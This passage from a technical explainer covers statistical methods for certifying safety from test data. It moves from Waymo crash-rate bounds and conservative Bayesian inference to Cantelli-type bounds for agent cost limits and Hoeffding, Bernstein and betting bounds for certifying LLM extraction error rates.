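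Insurance claims support the same conclusion. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than for human drivers in general, and 90% fewer than for drivers of recent-model cars. Evidence for the industry as a whole is more limited. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) covers every company that reports driverless crashes to the US regulator, but it compares types of crash without using mileage, so it cannot give failure rates.

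Waymo also reports 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had, or about three instead of 58. With three crashes observed, the 95% upper bound on the expected number is 7.8, so the true rate is very probably less than a seventh of the human one. The count excludes any crash whose police report Waymo could not obtain.

Results for single cities can be much weaker evidence than they look. Waymo's figures show a 100% reduction in serious crashes in both Los Angeles and Atlanta. Human drivers would have had about ten such crashes in Los Angeles, so having none there is strong evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers. In Atlanta, human drivers would have had about 1.9, and a fleet no safer than them would have a 15% chance of having none. The upper bound on Waymo's rate in Atlanta is 0.35 serious crashes per million miles, which is above the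 human rate of 0.22.

Waymo's main comparison counts fatal crashes together with serious-injury crashes, so at most three of the crashes were fatal. The upper bound on the fatal crash rate is 1.10 per 100 million miles if none was fatal, 1.75 if one was, and 2.9 if all three were. All of these are above the 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles that Kalra and Paddock used, so it remains uncertain whether Waymo's rate is below that figure.

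That comparison is rough because it sets fatal crashes against deaths and city streets against all US roads. Waymo advises against using national averages because crash rates vary greatly from place to place. Its own human benchmarks also exclude freeways. The large fall in serious injuries makes a fall in deaths likely, but we can conclude that deaths have fallen as much only if we assume that serious crashes are no more likely to be fatal when a driverless car is involved. Analysts have also noted that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026), so the bounds do not cover other roads.

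### Starting from a stated belief

Kalra and Paddock's calculation uses miles driven as its only evidence. In a reply that Jones quotes, Strigini accepts their conclusion for that case but considers the case unrealistic, because nobody would put a car on the road without other reasons to think it safe. A Bayesian calculation can include those reasons, but it normally requires a complete prior distribution, with a probability for every possible failure rate. Few assessors could justify such a distribution, and when the data contain very few failures, its details can determine the answer.

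*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only a few facts about their prior belief. Of all the priors that fit those facts, the method then finds the one that gives the least confidence in the system after testing.

Suppose the threshold h is the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and the developer's goal ε is a rate 100 times lower. Before road testing, the assessor is 90% confident that the car meets the goal. The worst prior puts the 90% exactly at ε, because a car at ε is less likely to produce a clean record than a safer one. It puts the other 10% just above h, where an unacceptable car is most likely to produce a clean record.

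A car at the goal would have about a 99% chance of driving 69 million miles without a death, and a car at the threshold would have about a 47% chance. Multiplying these chances by the prior probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 gives weights of 0.893 and 0.047. After such a record, the probability that the car is below the threshold is therefore at least 0.893/(0.893 + 0.047), or 95%.

In general, if θ is the prior confidence that the car meets the goal, reaching 95% takes about

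n = ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / (h − ε)

miles without a death. This is the same odds calculation that Kaur applied to benchmarks, with the two failure rates set by the worst case. Applying the method to a record with one death gives the last column below.

| Prior confidence that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers | Miles needed with no deaths | Miles needed with one death |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million | 1.96 billion |
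| 50% | 273 million | 1.76 billion |
| 90% | 69 million | 1.56 billion |

An assessor who starts out 50% confident that the car is safe needs almost exactly the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated, and one who starts out less confident needs more. An assessor who starts at 90% needs only 69 million miles, entirely because that prior leaves 10% doubt and the test only has to halve it. Unlike Kalra and Paddock's 95%, the assessor's final 95% is the probability that the particular car is safe, given the stated beliefs.

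One death removes most of the benefit of a strong prior. The method also needs a floor, the lowest death rate any car could have, which Zhao and colleagues set at one death per 10^15 miles to allow for hardware failures such as a burst tyre. After a death, the worst prior puts the 90% probability at this floor instead of at the goal, because a death would be almost impossible there. The large numbers in the last column therefore depend on a floor that is very hard to measure. With a floor of one death per 100 billion miles, the assessor who starts at 90% would need about 710 million miles instead of 1.56 billion.

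The 90% has to come from evidence other than the road test. Zhao and colleagues suggest building the car with a simple backup system, such as one that brings it to a safe stop, which engineers can verify by conventional methods without relying on machine learning. The assessor would then ask how many similar systems, verified the same way, had turned out to have no dangerous faults.

Littlewood and Strigini earlier calculated how many past successes this could take. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and the assessor started with no opinion about it, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Reaching 90% takes eight earlier successes. If success means a car 100 times safer than human drivers, confirming a single success by driving alone would take about 27 billion miles without a death.

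### When the software changes

All these calculations assume the system stays the same, but developers keep changing it. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make a system. Strictly, the count of failure-free hours starts again after every change, unless the tester has reason to think the new version is at least as safe as the old one.

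Zhao and colleagues calculate how strong that reason has to be. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough to certify it starting from a 90% prior. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, all the old miles count and the new version needs no further testing. At 99% certainty, it needs about 19 million miles of its own without a death. At 80%, it needs around 170 million, more than twice what the old version needed.

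The new version is harder to certify, even with evidence from the old one, because the assessor no longer has a direct 90% belief in the car under test. Being 90% confident in the old version and 80% confident that the new one is no worse guarantees only 70% confidence that the new one meets the goal. Starting from 70% with no earlier record, the assessor would need about 194 million miles, so the old miles help only slightly.

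A very long failure-free record for the old version can increase the testing that the new version needs. The record makes it more plausible that the old version was almost perfect, and in the worst case, if the old version was almost perfect, the new one is worse. Unless the assessor is certain that the update did no harm, the miles required of the new version eventually grow in proportion to the miles the old version drove.

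Waymo's 271.3 million miles were driven on a series of software releases. The company decides whether each release is safe enough from a written argument called a safety case, not from the crash record. Waymo (2026) put the total at just over 220 million miles at the end of March, so the fleet added about 50 million in the following three months. At that pace, a release running on the whole fleet would reach the 3.9 million miles of Kalra and Paddock's injury test in about a week, but would need about 16 months to reach the 275 million for deaths.

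## An agent with a cost limit: Chebyshev's and Cantelli's inequalities

Some failures are a matter of degree. Suppose a company lets a software agent buy computing time for its tasks, and a run fails if it costs more than $100. A tester could mark each run as a pass or a failure and use the exact binomial bound, but that ignores the difference between a $99 run and a $5 run. Three classical inequalities instead use the costs to bound the chance of failure. Markov's inequality uses only the mean cost, while Chebyshev's and Cantelli's also use the variance, the average squared distance from the mean.

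In this example the mean cost is $40 and the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is $20, so the limit is three standard deviations above the mean. For now, suppose the tester knows both numbers exactly.

### From Markov to Cantelli

Markov's inequality applies to any cost X that cannot be negative. Runs that cost at least a contribute at least a × P(X ≥ a) to the mean, and the other runs contribute at least zero, so

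P(X ≥ a) ≤ μ/a,

where μ is the mean. At most 40% of the agent's runs can reach $100, since any larger share would push the mean above $40 by itself.

Chebyshev's inequality follows from applying Markov's to the squared distance from the mean, as *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) shows. That squared distance is never negative, and its average is the variance, σ². A cost is at least d away from the mean exactly when its squared distance is at least d², so

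P(|X − μ| ≥ d) ≤ σ²/d².

With σ = 20 and d = 60, the bound is 1/9, or 11.1%.

Chebyshev's bound covers unusually cheap runs as well as unusually expensive ones, but only the expensive ones matter here. To get a one-sided bound, add a constant t ≥ 0 to X − μ before squaring. The average of (X − μ + t)² is σ² + t², and every run that costs at least μ + d has a square of at least (d + t)². Markov's inequality then gives

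P(X ≥ μ + d) ≤ (σ² + t²)/(d + t)².

This holds for every t, and the right side is smallest at t = σ²/d. Substituting that value gives Cantelli's inequality:

P(X ≥ μ + d) ≤ σ²/(σ² + d²).

Cantelli's bound for the agent is 400/4,000, or 10%. The improvement on Chebyshev's bound is larger when the limit is closer to the mean. For a limit one standard deviation above the mean, Chebyshev's bound is 100% and Cantelli's is 50%.

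Cantelli's bound is the best possible from the mean and variance alone, even though only about 0.13% of runs would exceed the limit if costs were normally distributed. A distribution in which 90% of runs cost $33.33 and the other 10% cost exactly $100 attains the bound. Its mean is $40, its standard deviation is $20, and 10% of runs reach the limit. (If the expensive runs cost a cent more, with the same mean and standard deviation, slightly under 10% of runs exceed the limit.) In general, the two costs are μ − σ²/d and μ + d, and the higher one has probability σ²/(σ² + d²). An agent that usually finishes cheaply but sometimes loops until something stops it could have costs much like these.

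### How far away the limit has to be

To bring Cantelli's bound down to a threshold ε, the limit must be at least √(1/ε − 1) standard deviations above the mean. This distance grows very quickly as the threshold falls:

| Failure-rate threshold | Cantelli | Vysochanskij–Petunin | Normal distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7.0 | 4.6 | 2.1 |
| 0.1% | 31.6 | 21.1 | 3.1 |
| One in a million | 1,000 | 667 | 4.8 |

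The Vysochanskij–Petunin inequality assumes that the distribution has a single peak. For limits more than about 1.29 standard deviations above the mean, its one-sided form gives 4/9 of Cantelli's bound, or 4.4% for the agent. *Non-Gaussian Chance-Constrained Trajectory Planning for Autonomous Vehicles under Agent Uncertainty* (Wang, Jasour and Williams, 2020) uses it to keep the chance of a collision below a threshold when planning routes for self-driving cars. If the distribution is also symmetric, Gauss's inequality lowers the agent's bound to 2.5%.

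The single-peak assumption is false for the looping agent above, which reaches its limit 10% of the time, more than the 4.4% the assumption would allow. Test data may not reveal the mistake, because a second peak that contains one run in 1,000 will usually be missing from a sample of a few hundred.

A tester who knows why there are several peaks can tighten the bound more safely. Wang and colleagues apply the inequality to each component of a mixed distribution and average the results. Suppose half of the agent's tasks are short, with a mean cost of $22, and half are long, with a mean of $58, both with a standard deviation of $8.72. The overall mean and standard deviation are still $40 and $20. By Cantelli's inequality, at most 1.2% of the short tasks and 4.1% of the long ones reach $100. Averaging these lowers the bound for all runs from 10% to 2.7%.

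### Training an agent to respect the limit

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, build the inequality into reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. Their method, Canary, looks for the highest reward subject to a constraint: the chance that a run's total cost exceeds a limit must be at most 2%. By Cantelli's inequality, it is enough that the mean cost is below the limit and

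49σ² ≤ (limit − μ)²,

which puts the limit at least seven standard deviations above the mean.

At each training step, the algorithm runs the current agent and estimates the mean and variance of its cost. It then makes the small change to the agent that should raise reward most while meeting both conditions. If no small change can meet them, the algorithm ignores reward for that step and works toward meeting the conditions, lowering the mean first if it is too high.

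If nearly every run has some cost, nearly every run helps to estimate the mean and variance. Counting the runs that exceed the limit uses less of the data. At a violation rate of 1%, a batch of 1,000 runs contains only about ten violations, and the count becomes noisier as the threshold falls. Tangri and Calliess prove that the relative error of Canary's estimates stays bounded as the threshold shrinks. However, their proof assumes a fixed bound on how far the largest costs can dominate the average squared cost, so it excludes agents whose variance comes mainly from extremely rare, high-cost runs.

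They trained agents 30 times in each of three simulated environments. The table gives the share of runs over the limit, followed by the average reward, for four of the five methods they compared:

| Method | Walking robot with a battery budget | Navigation around hazards | Grid with icy tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 69%; 1,321 | 51%; 69.0 | 31%; 1.00 |
| Counting violations | 3.0%; 203 | 6.0%; 12.1 | 4.1%; 0.96 |
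| Averaging the worst runs | 3.8%; 123 | 1.5%; 6.4 | 2.0%; 0.93 |
| Canary | 0.2%; 81 | 1.1%; 4.0 | 1.6%; 0.67 |

Canary is the only method whose average violation rate is below 2% in all three environments, although four of its 30 agents missed the target in the second and another four in the third. It lost 94% of the unconstrained reward in the first two environments and a third of it in the last, the icy grid. The other constrained methods also lost most of the reward in the first two, so much of that loss comes from having any cost constraint. The loss from using Cantelli's conservative bound is clearest on the icy grid. Averaging the worst runs kept 93% of the reward there with violations at about 2%, though only about half of the agents trained that way met the target.

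Cantelli's inequality does not certify most of these agents. In the first two environments, all of Canary's agents settled without meeting the condition on the variance. The limit was typically 6.1 standard deviations above the mean for the walking robot and 5.0 for the navigation task, which gives bounds of 2.6% and 3.8%. The measured rates were lower because the real cost distributions were less extreme than the worst case. The distributions were still far from normal, and assuming a normal distribution would have underestimated the violation rate by a factor of about two million for the walking robot and 30,000 for the navigation task.

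### When the mean and variance are estimates

Testers rarely know the true mean and variance. Suppose another agent's ordinary runs cost about $40, with a standard deviation of $4, but one run in 200 gets stuck and costs $1,000. With a limit of $200, only the stuck runs fail, so the true failure rate is 0.5%. The stuck runs raise the true mean to $44.80 and the true standard deviation to about $68. With these true values, Cantelli's inequality gives an upper bound of 16% on the failure rate, which is loose but correct.

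A tester who runs this agent 200 times has a 37% chance of never seeing it get stuck. If that happens, the estimated standard deviation is about $4, the limit appears to be 40 standard deviations above the mean, and Cantelli's formula gives a bound of 0.06%. This is an eighth of the true failure rate, and the tester can't detect the error from the test record. The exact binomial bound for 200 passes is 1.5%, which is correct because it is above the true rate. If all the ordinary runs cost exactly $40, the estimated variance would be zero and Cantelli's formula would give 0%, the same error that occurs with the Wald interval.

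The inequality holds for any distribution with the stated mean and variance, but no estimate of the variance from a sample is reliable for all distributions. Stellato, Van Parys and Goulart (2015) warn in *Multivariate Chebyshev Inequality with Estimated Mean and Variance* that the common practice of substituting estimates into Chebyshev's inequality can be unreliable. Canary's theoretical limits on violations during training also don't account for this estimation error.

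Some methods approximate the moments in other ways. In *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning*, Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2023) give a learning agent a probability model of how its surroundings respond to its actions. They use the model to estimate the mean and variance of the agent's risk of reaching an unsafe state within a few steps, then apply Cantelli's inequality. They call the resulting bound approximate because both moments are approximations.

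One way to restore the guarantee is to assume something about the tail. Hickernell, Jiang and colleagues (2012), in *Guaranteed Conservative Fixed Width Confidence Intervals Via Monte Carlo Sampling*, assume a cap K on the kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, divided by the squared variance. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. They then apply Cantelli's inequality to the sample variance, s², itself. After n runs, with 95% confidence, the true variance is below approximately

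s² / (1 − √(19(K − 1)/n)),

provided that n is greater than 19(K − 1). With K = 10 and 1,000 runs, the true variance is at most 1.7 times the estimate.

Hickernell and colleagues prefer capping the kurtosis to capping the variance because kurtosis doesn't depend on the units. Recording costs in cents instead of dollars multiplies the variance by 10,000 but leaves the kurtosis unchanged. The tester still has to justify the cap, however. Costs for the agent that gets stuck have a kurtosis of about 197, and with a cap of 200 the formula gives no bound until the test has about 3,800 runs. If none of those runs exceeded the limit, simple counting would already give a bound of 0.08%. Roughly, a cap of K assumes that the variance does not come mainly from events much rarer than one in K.

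Another approach bounds the cost of the next run instead of the failure rate. Saw, Yang and Mo published a version of Chebyshev's inequality for estimated moments in 1984, and Stellato and colleagues extend it to several quantities at once. After N runs, the chance that the next run lies at least λ sample standard deviations from the sample mean is no more than

⌊(N + 1)(N² − 1 + Nλ²)/(N²λ²)⌋ / (N + 1),

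where the brackets mean rounding down. The proof applies Chebyshev's reasoning to the list of all N + 1 costs. At most a fraction 1/k² of any list can lie k or more standard deviations from the list's own mean. If the runs are independent draws from one distribution, the last cost is no more likely than any other to be one of these outliers.

After 200 runs, a bound of 2% requires the limit to be 7.1 sample standard deviations above the sample mean, barely more than the seven that Cantelli's inequality requires when the true mean and standard deviation are known. But the bound after N runs never falls below 1/(N + 1), or about 0.5% for 200 runs, however far away the limit is.

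This percentage bounds the chance that an agent passes the test and then exceeds the limit on its next run, if the tester fixes λ in advance and certifies an agent only when the limit is at least λ sample standard deviations above the sample mean. It is not an upper confidence bound on the failure rate. An agent that gets stuck once in 100 runs has a 13% chance of completing 200 runs without getting stuck, and a 0.13% chance of doing so and then getting stuck on the next run. The 0.13% is within the 0.5% guarantee, but the agent still gets stuck 1% of the time after passing.

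The proof never uses the true variance, so this version works even when that variance is infinite. Suppose every run costs at least $1, and the chance that it costs more than x dollars is 1/x^1.5. The mean is $3 but the variance is infinite, so Cantelli's inequality gives a useless bound of 100%. Any sample still has a finite variance, which tends to grow as the tester adds runs, but substituting it for the true variance in Cantelli's inequality doesn't give a guaranteed bound. Markov's inequality needs only the true mean. For a limit of $100, it gives a bound of 3%, while the true rate is 0.1%.

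### Counting simulated runs instead

Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, give bounds that don't require the mean or variance. They run a robot's control policy repeatedly in a simulator and treat the total cost of each run as one draw. Their bound on the failure probability uses only the number of failures and matches the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound. They also use one of the highest costs in the sample to bound cost quantiles, such as the cost that 98% of runs do not exceed. Neither bound depends on how complicated the robot is or how large a cost can be, though their bounds on the average cost need a known maximum.

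For Canary's 2% threshold, 149 runs without a violation certify an agent at 95% confidence, whatever its cost distribution. A walking robot with a violation rate of 0.2% would pass that test 74% of the time, even though Cantelli's inequality could not certify it. The inequality is more useful during training, when the algorithm needs a quantity that changes smoothly as the agent improves.

Developers who train many agents and keep the one with the lowest bound weaken the guarantee, just as they would by publishing only the best of several tests. Vincent and colleagues correct for this by requiring higher confidence in each bound. With 30 agents, each needs 316 clean runs instead of 149 to keep 95% confidence in the chosen one.

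They checked the failure test on a simulated four-legged robot whose body had to stay within a set height range in at least 70% of runs. They used ten runs per test and allowed a false certification rate of 20%, so a policy passes if it fails at most once. They repeated the test 1,000 times for each of 20 policies. Each policy that fell short of the 70% requirement passed less than 20% of its tests.

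The guarantee applies to the simulator. If the real failure probability could exceed the simulated one by up to α, testers have to add α to the bound. With α at one percentage point, 149 clean runs support a bound of 3% instead of 2%. Testers need evidence about the real robot to set α, because the simulated runs don't measure how much the two probabilities differ.

### Cantelli's inequality for pass/fail results

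Pass/fail results avoid the problem of estimating the variance, because the failure rate determines it. If n tests are uncorrelated and each fails with probability p, the observed failure rate has mean p and variance p(1 − p)/n. A zero-failure result puts the observed rate exactly p below its mean. Cantelli's inequality applies below the mean as well as above it, so

P(no failures) ≤ [p(1 − p)/n] / [p(1 − p)/n + p²] = (1 − p)/(1 − p + np).

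The 95% upper bound is the largest p for which the right side is at least 0.05:

U = 0.95/(0.95 + 0.05n).

This bound is about 19/n, compared with 3/n for the exact bound. For AdvBench's 520 prompts, it is 3.5% instead of 0.57%. Lowering it to 1% takes 1,881 tests without a failure, instead of 299.

The bound is loose because Cantelli's limit on the chance of a clean result falls only in proportion to 1/n, while for independent tests the true chance, (1 − p)^n, falls exponentially. A system that fails 1% of the time has a 5% chance of passing all of 299 independent tests, but Cantelli's inequality guarantees only that the chance is at most 25%. The gap widens at higher confidence. At 99.9%, Cantelli's upper bound on the failure rate is about 999/n, compared with about 6.9/n from the exact formula for independent tests.

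In return, Cantelli's version requires only the right variance, not full independence between tests, so testers can legitimately put an effective sample size into it, which Kaur advised against for the Clopper–Pearson formula. For the earlier example of 520 prompts in 26 families, equivalent to 179 independent prompts, the bound is 9.6%. The beta-binomial model gives a far lower bound of 1.1%, but it assumes a particular shape for how failure rates vary between families, which Cantelli's version does not. Counting each family as one trial gives a slightly higher bound of 11%, but does not require the tester to know the correlation.

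## Error targets for text extraction: Hoeffding, Bernstein and betting bounds

Companies use language models to extract data from documents, such as the names in a news article or the amounts on an invoice. A wrong value looks like a right one, so a common safeguard is to let the model answer only when a confidence score is above a cut-off and send the other documents to a person. The tester has to show that the average error on the answered documents is below a target, say 5%.

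An extraction can be partly right, so pass/fail counting discards information. Testers often score each document with F1, which combines the share of extracted items that are correct with the share of correct items that the model found. The loss is 1 − F1, which runs from 0 for a perfect extraction to 1 for a complete miss. The methods below assume only that the documents are independent and the losses lie between 0 and 1, so testers don't need to know the variance or shape of the loss distribution.

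The running example is a model with no error on 70% of documents and a 10% error on the other 30%. Its average error is 3%, below the 5% target. The methods differ greatly in how many documents they need to show that the average is below the target.

### Hoeffding's inequality

Chebyshev's inequality comes from applying Markov's inequality to a squared distance. Hoeffding's *Probability Inequalities for sums of Bounded Random Variables* (1963, reprinted 1994) applies it to an exponential instead, which grows much faster and so penalises large deviations more. Let μ be the true average loss and L the loss on one document. For any λ > 0, the average of e^(λ(μ − L)) is at most e^(λ²/8). With n independent documents these exponentials multiply, and Markov's inequality then limits the chance that the sample average L̄ falls short of μ by x or more:

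P(L̄ ≤ μ − x) ≤ e^(nλ²/8 − nλx).

The right side is smallest at λ = 4x, where it equals e^(−2nx²). Setting that to δ, the permitted error probability, gives the upper confidence bound

U = L̄ + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

For 1,000 documents and δ = 5%, the added margin is 3.9 percentage points. The bound for the extraction model is therefore 6.9%, which is too high to certify it. Certifying it would take 3,745 documents.

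Hoeffding's margin is the same whether the model fails often or never, which makes the formula nearly useless for rare failures. For 520 AdvBench prompts without a failure, it gives an upper bound of 5.4%, compared with 3.5% from Cantelli and 0.57% from the exact bound. Because the margin shrinks only as 1/√n, a bound ten times lower takes a hundred times as many tests. Certifying a failure rate below 1% takes about 15,000 tests without a failure, compared with 299 using the exact bound, and certifying one below 0.1% takes about 1.5 million, compared with 2,995.

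This looseness comes from the term λ²/8, which amounts to assuming a variance of 1/4, the largest that a loss between 0 and 1 can have. The variance is that large only when half of the documents are perfect and half are complete misses. If 1% are complete misses and the rest are perfect, the variance is about 0.01.

Hoeffding's paper also contains a sharper form. An exponential curve bends upward, so for a given μ the average of e^(−λL) is largest when every loss is either 0 or 1, and it then equals 1 − μ + μe^(−λ). Keeping this expression instead of simplifying it leads to

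P(L̄ ≤ t) ≤ e^(−n·h), where h = t ln(t/μ) + (1 − t) ln((1 − t)/(1 − μ)).

The quantity h is the relative entropy, which measures how hard it is to mistake a coin that lands heads with probability μ for one that lands heads with probability t. When the test records no loss, t is zero, h is −ln(1 − μ), and the right side becomes (1 − μ)^n. This is the binomial probability of no failures in n trials, so the bound for AdvBench is again 0.57%. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) recovers the familiar formula by replacing h with the smaller quantity 2(t − μ)², and presents it only as an illustration.

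The two forms need the same assumptions, so there is little reason beyond convenience to use the simplified one. For the extraction model, the sharper form gives a bound of 4.5% after 1,000 documents and certifies the 5% target after 614. The sharper form is not exact once failures appear. With one failure in 520 prompts, it gives 1.10%, while Clopper–Pearson gives 0.91%. Bates and colleagues advise always using the exact binomial bound when the loss is pass/fail.

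### Using the variance in the sample

The relative-entropy form still treats every error as if it came from complete misses. The extraction model's losses have a variance of 0.0021. If the same 3% average came from complete misses on 3% of documents, the variance would be 0.029, about 14 times as large. Bennett's inequality takes advantage of a low variance V:

U = L̄ + √(2V ln(1/δ)/n) + ln(1/δ)/(3n).

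Bernstein's inequality requires the true variance. Using an estimate instead is risky for the same reason as with Cantelli's inequality: the sample may miss rare, large losses. A known range removes that risk, because if no loss can exceed 1, an event too rare to appear in the sample cannot add much to the variance.

Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, put a number on this. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true standard deviation is at most √(2 ln(1/δ)/(n − 1)) above the sample one. They use half of the permitted error probability for the variance and half for the mean, which gives the empirical Bernstein bound:

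U = L̄ + √(2V ln(2/δ)/n) + 7 ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)),

where V is now the sample variance. For the extraction model, this gives 4.3% after 1,000 documents and certifies the target after about 580, barely better than the relative-entropy form.

The last term is responsible. It makes up about two-thirds of the margin at 1,000 documents and is almost nine times the corresponding term in Bennett's inequality. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* says that estimating the variance widens the bound relatively little, which is true for large samples but not here. After a run with no observed failures, the bound is about 8.6/n, or 1.7% for AdvBench.

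### Betting that the error is below target

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, get tighter bounds from an imaginary game. A bettor starts with $1 and bets against the claim that the average error is 5% or more. Before each document, the bettor chooses a bet size κ. Once the loss L on that document is known, the bettor's wealth is multiplied by

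1 + κ(0.05 − L).

With κ = 1, a perfect extraction multiplies the wealth by 1.05, a 10% error by 0.95, and a complete miss by 0.05.

If the average error is 5% or more, then 0.05 − L is zero or negative on average, and no betting strategy can make the wealth grow on average. By Markov's inequality, the chance that the bettor finishes with $20 or more is at most 1/20. A tester who certifies the model when the wealth reaches 1/δ, here $20, therefore certifies such a model at most 5% of the time.

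In the running example, 160 documents would include about 112 perfect extractions and 48 with a 10% error. The tester's wealth would then be 1.05^112 × 0.95^48, or $20.13, which is enough to certify the model. To get an upper bound instead of a yes or no, the tester plays a separate game against every candidate value of the average error. The bound is the lowest value against which the tester has reached $20. After 1,000 documents, this bound is 3.4%.

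A bet of 1 suits this model because it never misses a document completely. If 3% of documents were complete misses and the rest were perfect, the bettor would lose 95% of the money on each miss, and the wealth would shrink even though the model meets the target. The best bet for these all-or-nothing errors is (0.05 − 0.03)/(0.05 × 0.95), or about 0.42. The table shows how many documents each method needs at 95% confidence if the sample has exactly the stated mix of losses. The average loss is 3% in both columns.

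| Method | 30% of documents have a 10% error | 3% of documents are complete misses |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding, simplified | 3,745 | 3,745 |
| Hoeffding, relative entropy | 614 | 614 |
| Empirical Bernstein | about 580 | about 1,250 |
| Betting with κ = 0.42 | about 370 | 614 |
| Betting with κ = 1 | 160 | never certifies |
| Exact binomial | does not apply | about 340 |

For all-or-nothing errors, the best fixed bet needs the same number of documents as the relative-entropy form, because its wealth grows by a factor of e^h per document. Both need nearly twice as many documents as the exact binomial bound.

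Testers rarely know the right bet in advance, so Waudby-Smith and Ramdas set each bet from the documents seen so far, betting more when the losses have varied little. Poor bets waste data but don't invalidate the result, as long as each bet depends only on earlier documents. Bates and colleagues compared the bounds on simulated losses, repeating each setting a million times. The betting bound was the tightest of the guaranteed methods for every partial-loss distribution they tried, and about as good as the best of the others for pass/fail losses. *Data-Adaptive Tradeoffs among Multiple Risks in Distribution-Free Prediction* (2024) also finds it typically tighter than any other bound with a proven finite-sample guarantee.

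*On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) reports that the older bounds are betting strategies too. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas explain why they are looser. Hoeffding's bound corresponds to a game in which the odds are slightly against the bettor even when the claimed average is correct, so some evidence is lost in every round.

### Stopping early

A tester can look at the bettor's wealth after every document and stop as soon as it reaches $20. Let q be the chance that this ever happens when the average error is 5% or more. A bettor who quits on reaching $20 still finishes with at most the original $1 on average, since no quitting rule turns a fair or unfavourable game into a profitable one. So 20q is at most 1, and q is at most 5%. This result is Ville's inequality, and it holds whenever the tester stops, while Markov's inequality holds only for a stopping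 point chosen in advance.

Bounds for a fixed sample size can lose their guarantee when the tester decides whether to continue after seeing the results. Suppose a tester wants to certify a failure rate below 1% with Clopper–Pearson. The tester runs 299 prompts and certifies the model if none has failed. Otherwise the tester continues to 473 prompts and allows one failure in total, then, if necessary, continues to 628 and allows two. If the model's true failure rate is 1%, each test on its own would pass it just under 5% of the time, but the sequence passes it 9.3% of the time. A fourth check would raise this further.

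The betting guarantee doesn't need independent documents either. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas show that it holds even if an adversary sees the earlier results and the next bet before choosing the distribution of the next loss, provided that the mean of that distribution never changes. This allows a good deal of dependence between documents. The guarantee doesn't cover a model whose average error rises after the test.

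### How often models can be certified in practice

*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) compared the simplified Hoeffding, empirical Bernstein and betting bounds on real extraction and question-answering tasks. The study tested 716 configurations, using six open-weight models with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters, eight datasets, up to six confidence scores and four error targets from 5% to 20%. Kotte used 60% of each dataset to choose a confidence cut-off and the rest to check the result, with δ set at 10%.

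Choosing the cut-off creates a multiple-testing problem, because each bound is valid only for a cut-off fixed in advance. Kotte starts with the strictest cut-off, relaxes it step by step, and stops at the first one that fails the test. This search can certify a bad cut-off only if the first bad one it tests passes, which happens at most 10% of the time. The search therefore needs no correction for the number of cut-offs it tries.

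The Hoeffding bound certified 51 configurations, Bernstein 72 and betting 80. No certified configuration exceeded its error target on the held-out documents. Over five random splits of the data, the betting test certified configurations 409 times and exceeded the target once. Betting helped most when data were scarce. With 10% of each dataset available for choosing the cut-off, it certified 4.2% of configurations, compared with 1.9% for Bernstein and 1.1% for Hoeffding.

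Even the best method certified only 11% of configurations. Of its 80 successes, 72 were among the 88 configurations whose losses had a variance below 0.1. On the easiest dataset, where models filled in structured JSON records, the average error was 3%. On the other seven, it ranged from 33% to 80%. Kotte notes that the JSON tasks came from templates, which may have made them unusually easy to certify. The three bounds therefore differ in this study mostly in how they perform on easy tasks.

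The ranking changed when Kotte relaxed the target. At a 30% target, Hoeffding certified 42 of 179 configurations, betting 41 and Bernstein 35. At 40%, the counts were 57, 55 and 48. Harder tasks became certifiable at these targets, and their errors have a high variance. Bernstein therefore gains little from estimating the variance, while its last term still loosens the bound. For example, if 15 of 100 answers are completely wrong, Kotte's version of Hoeffding gives a bound of 27% and Bernstein gives 31%, so Hoeffding meets a 30% target and Bernstein does not.

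This reversal comes from comparing two loose formulas. Kotte mentions that the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound, which combines the relative-entropy form with another inequality based on the binomial distribution, is never looser than the simplified Hoeffding bound. Kotte still prefers the simpler bounds because they almost never exceeded the target on test data, while Hoeffding–Bentkus did so in six of 479 cases (1.3%). That is far below the 10% the tester had agreed to accept, so it is a weak reason to give up the tighter bound.

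### The minimum share of abstentions

No statistical method can certify a model at a 10% target if it makes more errors than that and answers everything. Let μ be the average error over all documents, α the target and p the share of documents that the model answers. The answered documents contribute at most αp to the average, and the others at most 1 − p, since no loss exceeds 1. So μ ≤ αp + (1 − p), which rearranges to

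share of abstentions ≥ (μ − α)/(1 − α).

The 72-billion-parameter model has an average error of 24% when it extracts names from news articles. To meet a 10% target, it must abstain on at least 15.6% of the articles. A 3-billion-parameter model with an error of 42% must abstain on at least 35.6%. More test data can't lower these minimums, and they can be calculated before running any certification.

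This floor only partly explains why so few of the hard tasks could be certified, though Kotte argues that it is the reason. With a floor of 15.6%, the larger model could still answer 84% of the articles if its confidence score ranked the complete misses last, yet no cut-off for that model was certified at 10%. Kotte tested it with only two confidence scores, and across the study's models those scores barely distinguished good name extractions from bad ones (about 0.54, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking). Better confidence scores might therefore help more than better bounds.

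### When the documents change

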